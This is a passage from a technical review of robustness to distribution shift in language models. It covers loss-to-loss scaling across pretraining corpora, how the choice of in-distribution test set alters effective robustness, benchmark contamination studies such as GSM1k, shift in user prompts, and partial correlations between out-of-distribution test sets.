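The two confidence methods estimate exact match instead of F1, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. ALine's advantage is clearest on Reddit and Amazon, where scores fall furthest and a reliable estimate is most useful.

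An error of 3.6% on a true score of 80 F1 is 2.9 points, the same size as Delphi's lead over SpanBERT on the Amazon questions, which was among the larger advantages in the 2020 leaderboard study. The estimates are accurate enough to predict that a model will do badly on product reviews, but too coarse to show whether one training method is a few points more robust than another.

The method failed when the researchers skipped fine-tuning and used zero-shot prompts to test OLMo-7B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. ID and OOD F1 were only weakly correlated, as were ID and OOD agreement. Effective robustness evidently varied a great deal during pretraining. Users can at least detect this failure without labels by checking whether the correlation in agreement is weak. For their main comparison, the researchers excluded every test set where the R² between ID and OOD agreement was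 0.95 or less.

### Relating one loss to another

The evidence that the corpus matters comes from base models without fine-tuning. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared the models' losses instead of their task scores. A language model's loss on a text is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A loss of 2.9 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2.9, or about 5.5%. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, or about 18 in this example. Lower values of both are better.

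They measured validation loss on held-out text from several corpora. For tasks such as multiple-choice questions, they measured test loss, the loss on the words of the correct answer when they follow the question. The model doesn't have to choose or write an answer for this, so test loss can improve while accuracy remains at chance, as happened with one model on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

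Let x and y be two datasets and p the pretraining corpus. The relation between the losses L_x and L_y follows a shifted power law, a formula that Mayilvahanan and colleagues took from work by Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024):

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x|p)^κ + E_y|p

E_x|p and E_y|p are the lowest losses on x and y that a model could reach with unlimited size and unlimited data from corpus p. K and κ are fitted constants. Taking logarithms gives

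ln(L_y − E_y|p) ≈ ln K + κ · ln(L_x − E_x|p)

This is a straight line with slope κ, much like the line between ID and OOD scores on the logit scale. There is a simple reason to expect a power law. If the excess of each loss over its minimum shrinks as a power of training compute C, say C^(−r) for x and C^(−s) for y, then eliminating C makes the excess for y proportional to the excess for x raised to the power s/r.

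A training change that only improves models moves them down the same curve. If a change alters the curve's constants, the models form a new curve, and their test loss differs from that of other models with the same validation loss. This difference is the counterpart of effective robustness for losses, except that lower values are better.

### Changing one part of pretraining at a time

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from models they trained and others from published models with up to 20 billion parameters. They pretrained each of their own models, which had at most about 420 million parameters, on one of three corpora: FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational content), C4 (a broader filtered web crawl), or the parts of the Pile without copyright restrictions. For each configuration, they fitted a curve to between 200 and 800 checkpoints.

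Their baseline was a Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu. They changed one factor at a time and measured the area between the old and new curves over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte. This unit measures loss per byte of text, so it allows comparisons between models whose tokenizers split text differently.

| What changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
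| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

Dividing by the width of the range gives an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte when the corpus changes and at most 0.01 when anything else does. The architecture change was large, from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which processes text by updating a compact internal state. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly.

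The strength of the corpus's effect is easier to see in individual models. The next table shows Llama and Mamba models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, PIQA tests physical common sense, ARC-Easy has simpler science questions, and MMLU has exam questions from many subjects. The final column also includes ARC-Challenge.

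| Corpus and model | Mean validation loss | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy | MMLU | Mean test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, Llama | 3.58 | 3.02 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu, Mamba | 3.63 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| C4, Llama | 3.58 | 2.95 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| C4, Mamba | 3.61 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, Llama | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
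| The Pile, Mamba | 3.41 | 3.23 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 4.51 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same mean validation loss, but their mean test losses differ by 0.74. More than four fifths of that difference comes from MMLU, whose exam questions resemble the educational pages in FineWeb-Edu. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA.

Architecture matters much less than the corpus, but it has some effect. Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu both have a loss of 2.90 on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, but Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy is 0.46 lower. A smaller pair of models shows a similar gap. With the other two corpora, neither architecture has a consistent advantage on ARC-Easy.

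Some published models also did not fall on the curves that matched their corpus and architecture. These models use the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, whereas the models trained for the study use separate weights. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this difference as the cause but did not test it.

Their main result resembles an earlier one for models trained on captioned images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) attributed CLIP's unusual robustness mainly to its training data.

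### Which corpus looks better

The pretraining corpus may shift the curve without being better or worse overall. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, showed that the ranking of two corpora can depend on the text used to measure validation loss. When that text was C4, models trained on RedPajama did better on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, than C4-trained models with the same loss. When it was program code, the C4-trained models did better.

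The Mamba models in the table are another example. The model trained on C4 has a lower loss on HellaSwag than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu (2.94 against 3.01), even though its loss on FineWeb-Edu text is higher (3.31 against 2.90). Judged by FineWeb-Edu loss, C4 is therefore the better corpus for HellaSwag. The ranking reverses if the models are judged by C4 loss, because a smaller Mamba trained on C4 has a much lower loss on C4 text than the FineWeb-Edu model (3.25 against 3.66) but a slightly higher loss on HellaSwag (3.03 against 3.01). The result depends on which text is used because each model has an advantage on text like its own training data.

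Lourie and colleagues also found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as validation loss fell. They measured task performance, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer, which usually changes more smoothly. A regular relationship between losses therefore doesn't guarantee a regular trend in task scores.

Controlled experiments with other corpora confirm that the best corpus depends on the test. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) pretrained matching models on 10 or 37 million words from either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or BabyLM, a mixture of speech to children, dialogue, simple Wikipedia articles and similar text. They compared ten pairs of models and repeated each comparison with a second random seed.

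Models trained on BabyLM were better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in all 20 comparisons. Models trained on Britannica were better in 18 of 20 at tracking objects through a series of operations, such as moving things between boxes. In the main small model trained on 10 million words, BabyLM led by 7.6 points on grammar and Britannica by 19.6 on tracking. Britannica's lead shrank to 4.9 points with 37 million words, and tracking scores varied considerably between training runs. These models are tiny by current standards, and grammar and tracking are different tasks, not one task with data from two sources. Even so, one corpus being generally better can't explain why the ranking reversed between the tasks.

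*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested the effect of content more directly, with over 500 models. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to training examples from ten benchmarks, kept the top tenth by default, and pretrained models on them. These models needed about half the computation to match models trained on a strong existing selection of web text. They improved on nine of the ten benchmarks but were weaker elsewhere. When the researchers instead selected documents by similarity to 39 other benchmarks, the resulting models still matched or beat those trained on the existing selection on the original ten. A broader corpus therefore seems to help with tasks that its makers did not plan for, which is closer to what OOD robustness requires.

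### Training methods that shift the curve on the same corpus

If the corpus alone determined the curve, models with the same corpus and pretraining loss would always have the same abilities. This holds in some recent tests. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with 4 to 134 million parameters on one corpus, using two versions of the transformer that place the normalization layers differently. On tasks such as ARC-Easy, accuracy followed the same trend with pretraining loss in both versions.

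*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a counterexample. It changes how the optimizer, the procedure that updates a model's weights, combines batches of text. Optimizers usually average the updates computed from several batches. Nexus instead takes a small step on each batch in turn and uses the total movement as the update. This favours weights at which different sources of text produce similar updates, and Chen and colleagues argue that such weights should also suit sources the model has not seen.

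They compared Nexus with AdamW, a standard optimizer, using the same data.

| Model | Pretraining loss | OOD loss | Mean score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, AdamW | 1.826 | 1.433 | 21.9 |
| 1 billion parameters, Nexus | 1.826 | 1.428 | 23.6 |
| 3 billion parameters, AdamW | 1.606 | 1.302 | 37.1 |
| 3 billion parameters, Nexus | 1.602 | 1.290 | 40.3 |

The larger Nexus model does better than a line through the two AdamW models predicts. Its OOD loss is 0.010 below the predicted 1.300, and its mean score is 2.9 points above the predicted 37.4. The gain from Muon, another optimizer, was close to the trend. Muon lowered pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised the mean score by 2.3 points, compared with the 2.0 that the line predicts. More than half of the larger Nexus model's gain comes from one benchmark of school maths problems, where its score rose from 44 to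 59.

Even conventional training settings may matter more than the 2025 study suggests. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during pretraining, sometimes had similar pretraining losses but different downstream performance. In some groups, a model with a lower pretraining loss did worse downstream. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried only two values of weight decay and acknowledged that an unconventional optimization method might produce a new curve.

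The training objective can also shift the relation. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained models on FineWeb-Edu with distillation, which trains a student model partly on the text and partly on a teacher model's next-token probabilities. When a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a teacher of the same size with the same amount of training, the student's perplexity improved by 1.0% on FineWeb-Edu and by an average of 3.5% on eleven other corpora.

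Ordinary training also tends to produce larger gains on other corpora than on FineWeb-Edu, so a larger gain there isn't enough to put the student above the trend. When Lu and Liu increased the training text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 50 to 100 billion tokens, perplexity fell by 7.4% on FineWeb-Edu and by 10.9% on the other corpora, about one and a half times as much. At that ratio, a gain of 1.0% on FineWeb-Edu would come with a gain of about 1.5% elsewhere, so distillation still seems to add about two percentage points beyond that. This estimate is rough because the two averages over corpora are calculated slightly differently.

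### Whether the two results conflict

The eleven fine-tuned models can follow a single trend while base models have separate loss curves. Fine-tuning on the same labelled data probably removes some of the differences between base models, much as it removed the effective robustness of pretrained image models in experiments by Andreassen and colleagues. The new output layers also learn the task entirely from SQuAD or MultiNLI, whatever the pretraining corpus.

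Differences between corpora can't explain the scatter among the OLMo-7B checkpoints, because the checkpoints come from the same pretraining run. The scatter therefore isn't further evidence that base models differ until fine-tuning brings them together. By the loss-to-loss result, the checkpoints should lie on one curve. A likelier reason for the scatter is the use of F1, which for an untuned model depends on whether it writes a short answer or a long sentence. That may change from one checkpoint to the next, but it doesn't affect the loss on the correct answer. Part of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the difference between the two ways of scoring, and would remain without any fine-tuning.

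The tasks differ too. In SquadShifts, the passage contains the answer, so a model needs little outside knowledge. The largest differences between corpora in the loss study appeared on MMLU, where the model has to know the answer already. The findings on the amount of pretraining text also suggest that the task matters, since more text improved robustness in inference and sentiment analysis but made little difference in question answering.

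Finally, the corpora behind the fine-tuned models may have been too similar to reveal an effect. Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that base models pretrained on scientific or legal text were often less robust after fine-tuning than models pretrained on general text, which suggests that fine-tuning doesn't erase every difference between corpora. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune the Llama models pretrained on FineWeb-Edu, C4 and the Pile, which share an architecture and a size, on SQuAD and compare their SquadShifts scores at equal SQuAD scores.

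## Which test set counts as in-distribution for a pretrained model

Effective robustness depends on which test set supplies the ID score. SQuAD is the obvious choice for a model fine-tuned on it, but not for a zero-shot model, which has never trained on SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues used SQuAD as the ID test set for both kinds of model and found prompted models above the trend. Fine-tuning on SQuAD gives a model an advantage on that test set that it loses on other datasets. A zero-shot model lacks this advantage, so its SQuAD score is lower and the trend predicts a low OOD score. An ordinary OOD score can then be above the prediction and look like effective robustness.

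### Image models that swap places

Shi and colleagues showed that this problem can reverse a comparison between image models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images, and used ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. With ImageNet as the ID test, the YFCC models' line was above the ImageNet models' line, except at very low accuracies. When they instead used held-out YFCC images as the ID test, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher, so each group looked robust when the ID test came from the other group's training data.

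YFCC has no class labels, so the researchers made some by matching the images' tags to the names of ImageNet classes. They kept only images that matched a single class, which left 22,550 test images in 451 classes. These labels are noisier than ImageNet's, but the method works on any collection of captioned images.

The choice of ID test set also changed the result for CIFAR-10. Miller, Taori and colleagues found in 2021 that ImageNet models lie above the CIFAR-10 trend when tested on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues confirmed this using CIFAR-10.2, another re-collection of the dataset, as the OOD test. But when they used ImageNet images of the same ten classes as the ID test, the ImageNet models fell below the models trained on CIFAR-10.

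### Predicting the OOD score from two ID scores

Their solution is to use one ID test set for each source of training data. If x and y are a model's scores on the two sets, the baseline becomes

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

On the logit scale this baseline is a plane instead of a line.

Fitting a plane requires models with many combinations of x and y. Shi and colleagues trained some models on 5% to 50% of a dataset to vary their overall accuracy, and others on mixtures of two datasets to vary the balance between the two scores. The table gives average effective robustness in percentage points. The CLIP rows compare ImageNet models with models trained on captioned images, and LAION is a second collection of captioned images.

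| Models | OOD test | One ID test set | Two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models | CIFAR-10.2 | +3.91 | +0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 models | CIFAR-10.2 | −1.65 | −0.76 |
| CLIP trained on YFCC | Mean of four sets | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| CLIP trained on LAION | Mean of four sets | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet models, compared with LAION | Mean of four sets | −5.05 | −0.02 |

Because the single baseline is fitted to all the groups together, the ImageNet models lie about as far below it as the LAION models lie above it. The 11-point gap between them disappears when the baseline uses both ID scores. Adding the second score also makes the predictions far more accurate, raising R² from 0.216 to 0.982 for ImageNet and LAION models tested on ImageNet-R.

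Some improvement was inevitable, because a plane has one more adjustable weight than a line and was fitted to these same models. A stricter check uses models left out of the fit. One such model, a published CLIP model trained on the much larger LAION-400M, had an average effective robustness of 22.59 points with one ID test set and 1.30 with two. On ImageNet-R, which consists of artistic renditions, its effective robustness fell from 39.80 points to 7.49, so the plane explains most but not all of its advantage there.

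Weight averaging also kept part of its advantage. LAION-trained CLIP models whose weights were averaged from before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet had a mean effective robustness of 4.68 points, compared with 2.01 for ordinary fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because it is unclear what an averaged model's training distribution is.

They conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers, which is compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP owes its robustness to its training data. If LAION contains many drawings, a model trained on it learns to recognise drawings, and its score on held-out LAION images reflects that skill. CLIP's accuracy on drawings is the same in both calculations, but adding the second axis makes it possible to predict the part that was counted as effective robustness when only the first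 axis was used.

One ID test set is still appropriate for models trained on the same data. Shi and colleagues recommend the two-axis method mainly for comparing models with different training data. They found that the two methods can rank models trained on the same data quite differently. Among the LAION models tested on ImageNetV2, the rankings were negatively correlated (Kendall's τ = −0.49).

### A two-axis test for language models

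The same reversal could happen in question answering, as this invented example shows. Suppose the second ID test consists of questions about ordinary web pages, which resemble the pretraining text, and a large reference collection gives w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = −0.3. All three models below lie exactly on this plane.

| Invented model | SQuAD | Web questions | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, weaker | 80 | 60 | 64.5 |
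| Fine-tuned, stronger | 90 | 70 | 77.2 |
| Prompted | 75 | 85 | 75.3 |

On the SQuAD axis, a line through the two fine-tuned models predicts an OOD score of 59.2 for the prompted model, which appears to have an effective robustness of 16.1 points. On the web axis, the line through the same two models predicts 92.3, so the prompted model appears to be 17.0 points below the trend. When both axes are used to predict the OOD score, the prompted model's effective robustness is zero.

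The real prompted models might or might not behave like this one. Finding out would require a labelled question-answering test drawn from the pretraining text, and therefore base models whose pretraining text is public. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which can't be applied directly to models with private training data, including GPT-3 and most of the strongest current models.

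The reference collection would also need models between the two extremes, such as models fine-tuned on different mixtures of SQuAD and web questions. All models would have to answer in the same format, because extra words would otherwise lower the prompted models' scores on both axes. The two ID sets should also resemble each other more than either resembles the OOD sets. This last condition is hard to meet with the datasets in the 2022 study. Several of them use Wikipedia passages, and many pretraining corpora include Wikipedia, so for a prompted model these datasets may be at least as close to its training data as SQuAD is.

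Nobody seems to have published such a test by December 2026, although Shi and colleagues named distribution shifts in language as a possible extension. The closest work is by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that the pretraining corpus largely determines how a base model's losses on different texts relate. This makes it plausible that some of the prompted models' advantage comes from familiarity with the pretraining text. But they studied losses and included no models fine-tuned on SQuAD, so we can't use their results to estimate how much.

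### What the objection leaves standing

A developer who doesn't know what texts a system will have to handle may still do better with a prompted model. The choice of ID test changes the predicted OOD score but not the actual one. In Si and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3 scored higher than a fully fine-tuned T5 on OOD data, and that lead would remain whichever ID test was used. In the study by Awadalla and colleagues, the best prompted and fine-tuned models were level on OOD data, so the advantage of prompting there is that it needs less labelled data.

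In the invented example, the stronger fine-tuned model does slightly better than the prompted model on OOD data and much better on SQuAD, but its lowest score is 70, while the prompted model's is 75. Fine-tuning is the better choice for a developer who expects passages like SQuAD's. A developer who could face any of the three kinds of text and most wants to avoid poor performance is better off prompting.

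A two-axis test could change the explanation for prompted models' advantage. If these models lay on the plane, their advantage would come from broad training data, and prompting a model pretrained on a narrow corpus should not give the same benefit. If they lay above it, there would be better reason to think that leaving the weights unchanged itself helps.

### How contamination moves a model off the trend

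The objection depends on the prompted model not having trained on the in-distribution task, which is often doubtful when the pretraining corpus has trillions of tokens. Test items in the training data (contamination) can make a model look more or less robust, depending on which test set they come from.

A model with 80 F1 on SQuAD and 59.8 on the Amazon questions lies on the two-point line from the worked example. If leaked SQuAD questions raise its SQuAD score to 85 and leave its Amazon score unchanged, the line predicts 67.1 on Amazon, and its effective robustness falls from 0 to −7.3. If instead leaked Amazon questions raise its Amazon score by 5 points, its effective robustness rises to +5. The model hasn't become better or worse at reading unfamiliar text in either case. When both tests leak, the errors partly cancel, and effective robustness may look normal.

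Training on similar tasks can also change a model's effective robustness, even if the training data includes none of the test items. A base model trained on many short-answer questions will learn to leave out unnecessary words, which raises its accuracy on both the in-distribution and shifted test sets but removes the apparent robustness that those words had produced.

### New school maths problems

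The most direct way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 new problems written by people without help from language models. As with the new Wikipedia test for SQuAD, the new questions should differ from the old ones only in being new.

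The annotators saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new problems that needed the same number of steps. A second person then solved each of the 2,108 drafts independently, and the 1,419 with matching answers remained. A quality audit reduced these to 1,375, and the researchers then dropped some more so that the size of the answers would match GSM8K's.

Checks suggest that GSM8K and GSM1k are about equally hard. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a group of five, with the other four from GSM8K, succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, also scored about the same on both sets.

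In tests between April and July 2024, the largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was about 8 points. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on GSM1k's new problems. The strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models with large drops could still solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but solved over half of it.

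To see whether memorisation was responsible, Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems, assuming that models assign higher probability to text they have trained on. That probability had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop in accuracy, so memorisation probably explains part of the drop. But one of the models with the largest drops assigned the GSM8K problems a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models lost little accuracy on GSM1k even though they assigned the GSM8K problems a high probability and their developers had found a few of those problems in the training data.

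Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also overfit indirectly, by collecting training data that resemble a benchmark or by choosing the checkpoint that scores best on it. Miller and colleagues looked for the second practice, a form of adaptive overfitting, among systems on the SQuAD leaderboard and did not find it. Those systems all trained on the same public SQuAD questions, whereas developers of general-purpose models choose their own data, which gives them more ways to favour a particular test.

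### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this indirect route in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training, such as adding question-answer pairs to the pretraining text or choosing the mixture of web pages by how well the resulting models do on benchmarks. They don't regard this as cheating, but it makes models hard to compare.

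They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on GSM8K and the multiple-choice test MMLU. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around then. They then fitted

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which accuracy begins to rise above chance, and r is chance accuracy. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. Much like effective robustness, θ is a height above a trend, but with compute in place of the ID score.

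At equal compute, newer models were ahead by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. After fine-tuning, the gap between newer and older models (θ) was small and no longer statistically significant. Older models gained a great deal from the fine-tuning and newer ones comparatively little, as would be expected if the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

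Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models on task data. This gave them an advantage over their untuned versions similar to the newer models' advantage, and fine-tuning both groups further removed it. The second experiment changed the question format. Researchers usually score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by computing how probable a model finds each answer as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage under this scoring, but they were well ahead when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as in MMLU. On MMLU itself, the advantage disappeared when they scored the answers as continuations.

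Memorised test items can't easily explain this, since the same questions showed a large gap in one form and none in the other. The newer models seem to have been better mainly at answering multiple-choice questions. A test that plots multiple-choice accuracy against accuracy on short written answers could have the same problem, because practice with one form would shift a model along only one axis.

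The finding also complicates comparisons between pretraining corpora. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that some "higher quality" corpora may simply contain more material that resembles the benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* deliberately selected pretraining data for this resemblance. A benchmark used to select data is arguably close to in-distribution for the resulting model, even if the model has never seen a test question.

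Fine-tuning every model on the same task data makes comparisons between base models fairer, but it would be the wrong correction for the zero-shot result because, as Andreassen and colleagues showed, fine-tuning can remove the robustness a researcher wants to measure. Such a comparison shows which base model performs better after adaptation, but not how either performs without it.

### Reworded test items and practice at test time

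Recent studies have made it harder to decide which data counts as ID. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on reworded test items. Accuracy rose on other items from the same benchmark that had no reworded versions in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that were only about similar topics had no such effect. At realistic rates of contamination, reworded items could raise accuracy on the held-out items at least as much as exact copies.

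Ordinary fine-tuning on SQuAD produces the same pattern, a gain on the ID test that carries over poorly to other sources. If a supposedly zero-shot model had reworded SQuAD questions in its training data, it would be partly adapted to SQuAD, and the usual searches for matching strings of words would not reveal this.

Some developers now search for matches in meaning too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026), a paper on training models to work in a computer's command line, compares each of its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It checks for shared strings, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can find reworded items, but it can't show how much a model has benefited from practising the same kind of task.

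Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, correct for that benefit without a separate training set. They first train a model by reinforcement learning on a single labelled example to teach it the form of the task. Then they train it on the test questions without their answers, rewarding each answer that matches the majority of its attempts.

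They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions were 27 points better on average, but those scores came from different papers, so differences in testing may have contributed to the gap. After the extra training, the gap almost vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, kept a consistent advantage, so familiarity with the task doesn't explain every gain from fine-tuning.

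The models were trained on the test questions, without the answers, before being scored on them. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a test set and scored them on the other half, with nearly the same results. But both halves come from the same source. The method deliberately makes the test set in-distribution, so it can compare models' capabilities on a benchmark but can't measure how well they perform on data from a different source.

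### Measuring shift in what users ask

People use general-purpose models for so many tasks that no single labelled dataset is the natural ID test. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, therefore define shift in terms of users' prompts. ID data are the prompts a model saw during instruction fine-tuning, and OOD data are prompts from a later period, a different group of users or a different place.

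One study built 192 pairs of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data from English prompts in WildChat, a public record of conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. For each pair, it fine-tuned one copy of a base model on the ID prompts and another on prompts from the same source as the OOD test, with the OpenAI models' responses as training targets. GPT-4o then judged which copy responded better to 100 OOD prompts. The base models were Llama3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

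The table shows how often the copy trained on in-distribution prompts won, lost or tied. MAUVE measures how much two collections of text overlap, and values near 1 mean they are similar. Random samples from WildChat scored 0.96.

| Source of the shift | Pairs | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

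The paper's "73% average loss" is the average share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in quality. The disadvantage over time was modest but tended to grow with the delay between the training and test prompts. It was small partly because of the study design, in which the competing copy was trained on the earlier months as well as the test month.

The results for user groups are harder to explain. Their prompts overlap more than prompts from different periods do, yet the ID copy almost never won. One possible reason is that some heavy users repeatedly sent the same template with small changes. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but near-duplicates of a test prompt could remain in the training data from the same group and would favour the copy trained on them. Such soft contamination is unlikely to account for such lopsided results in every group, though.

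The 56 pairs include every combination of eight user groups in both directions, and the 72 location pairs do the same for nine places. A copy trained on Paris prompts therefore usually beats one trained on Tokyo prompts on a Paris test and loses to it on a Tokyo test. Shi and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with ImageNet and YFCC. The head-to-head results can't show whether either copy is more robust, because they give no separate ID and OOD scores from which to fit a baseline. Comparing their robustness would require scoring every copy on prompts from both places and from a third place that neither had trained on.

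## Whether robustness on one test set carries over to another

A model's effective robustness also depends on which OOD test set is used to measure it. Many studies average it over several test sets, as Awadalla and colleagues did with fifteen datasets. Most of those datasets showed about the same pattern, but on SearchQA most zero-shot and in-context models lost their advantage. The average helps predict robustness on new data only if models above the trend on one test set tend to be above it on others.

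### Removing the effect of in-distribution accuracy

Better models score higher on nearly every test, so raw OOD scores on two test sets would correlate even if robustness on one were unrelated to robustness on the other. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, therefore used partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together after subtracting what a third predicts for each of them.

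The table shows an invented model at four checkpoints during fine-tuning, with two OOD test sets, A and B.

| ID score | Score on A | Line predicts | Residual | Score on B | Line predicts | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 54 | 55 | −1 |
| 70 | 56 | 58 | −2 | 63 | 60 | +3 |
| 80 | 64 | 66 | −2 | 62 | 65 | −3 |
| 90 | 76 | 74 | +2 | 71 | 70 | +1 |

The scores on A and B correlate at 0.91, but only because both follow the ID score. The correlation between the residuals on A and those on B is exactly zero, so knowing that a checkpoint is above the trend on A doesn't help predict whether it is above the trend on B.

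In general, for an OOD set d and a checkpoint t,

e_d(t) = OOD score on d − f_d(ID score)

partial correlation of d₁ and d₂ = corr(e_d₁, e_d₂)

Here f_d is a curve fitted separately for each OOD set. The residual e is calculated like effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from checkpoints of one model instead of a collection of models. Boglioni and colleagues mainly used a flexible curve, but straight lines gave much the same results.

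### Seven models on eight inference datasets

Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and three sizes of OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion), each on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MultiNLI or SNLI. They used LoRA and the existing output layer, and repeated this three times. They tested checkpoints from throughout each run on whichever of the two datasets they hadn't used for fine-tuning, and on six more. RTE, SciTail (science exam questions) and WNLI (sentences with ambiguous pronouns) are ordinary test sets, while HANS, ANLI and PAWS are adversarial. They removed all "neutral" examples, so the task was only to classify whether one sentence entails the other, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

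The partial correlations showed no general pattern. The correlation between two test sets depended on the model, and could be strongly positive in one and negative in another. The correlations didn't become stronger in larger models, and neither training set gave consistently stronger ones.

The accuracies of the largest models show how much the choice of test set can matter. The table gives averages over three runs with 128 examples, using the checkpoint with the best in-distribution accuracy.

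| Test set | OPT 30B, trained on MultiNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on MultiNLI | OPT 30B, trained on SNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 89.0 (ID) | 87.4 (ID) | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SNLI | 86.8 | 81.8 | 96.1 (ID) | 98.0 (ID) |
| RTE | 71.2 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| SciTail | 74.7 | 53.7 | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| WNLI | 50.7 | 68.2 | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| HANS | 59.3 | 61.5 | 58.8 | 66.7 |
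| ANLI | 53.0 | 68.3 | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| PAWS | 48.6 | 66.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Mean of the seven OOD sets | 63.5 | 67.1 | 63.9 | 70.2 |

When trained on MultiNLI, OPT and OLMo2 have similar in-distribution accuracy, but OPT scores 21 points higher on SciTail and OLMo2 scores 18 points higher on PAWS. Which model looks more robust therefore depends on which of these datasets is used for testing. OLMo2's scores varied a lot between runs when it was trained on MultiNLI, but the models trained on SNLI show the same reversal with much less variation.

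### What correlations within a training run can show

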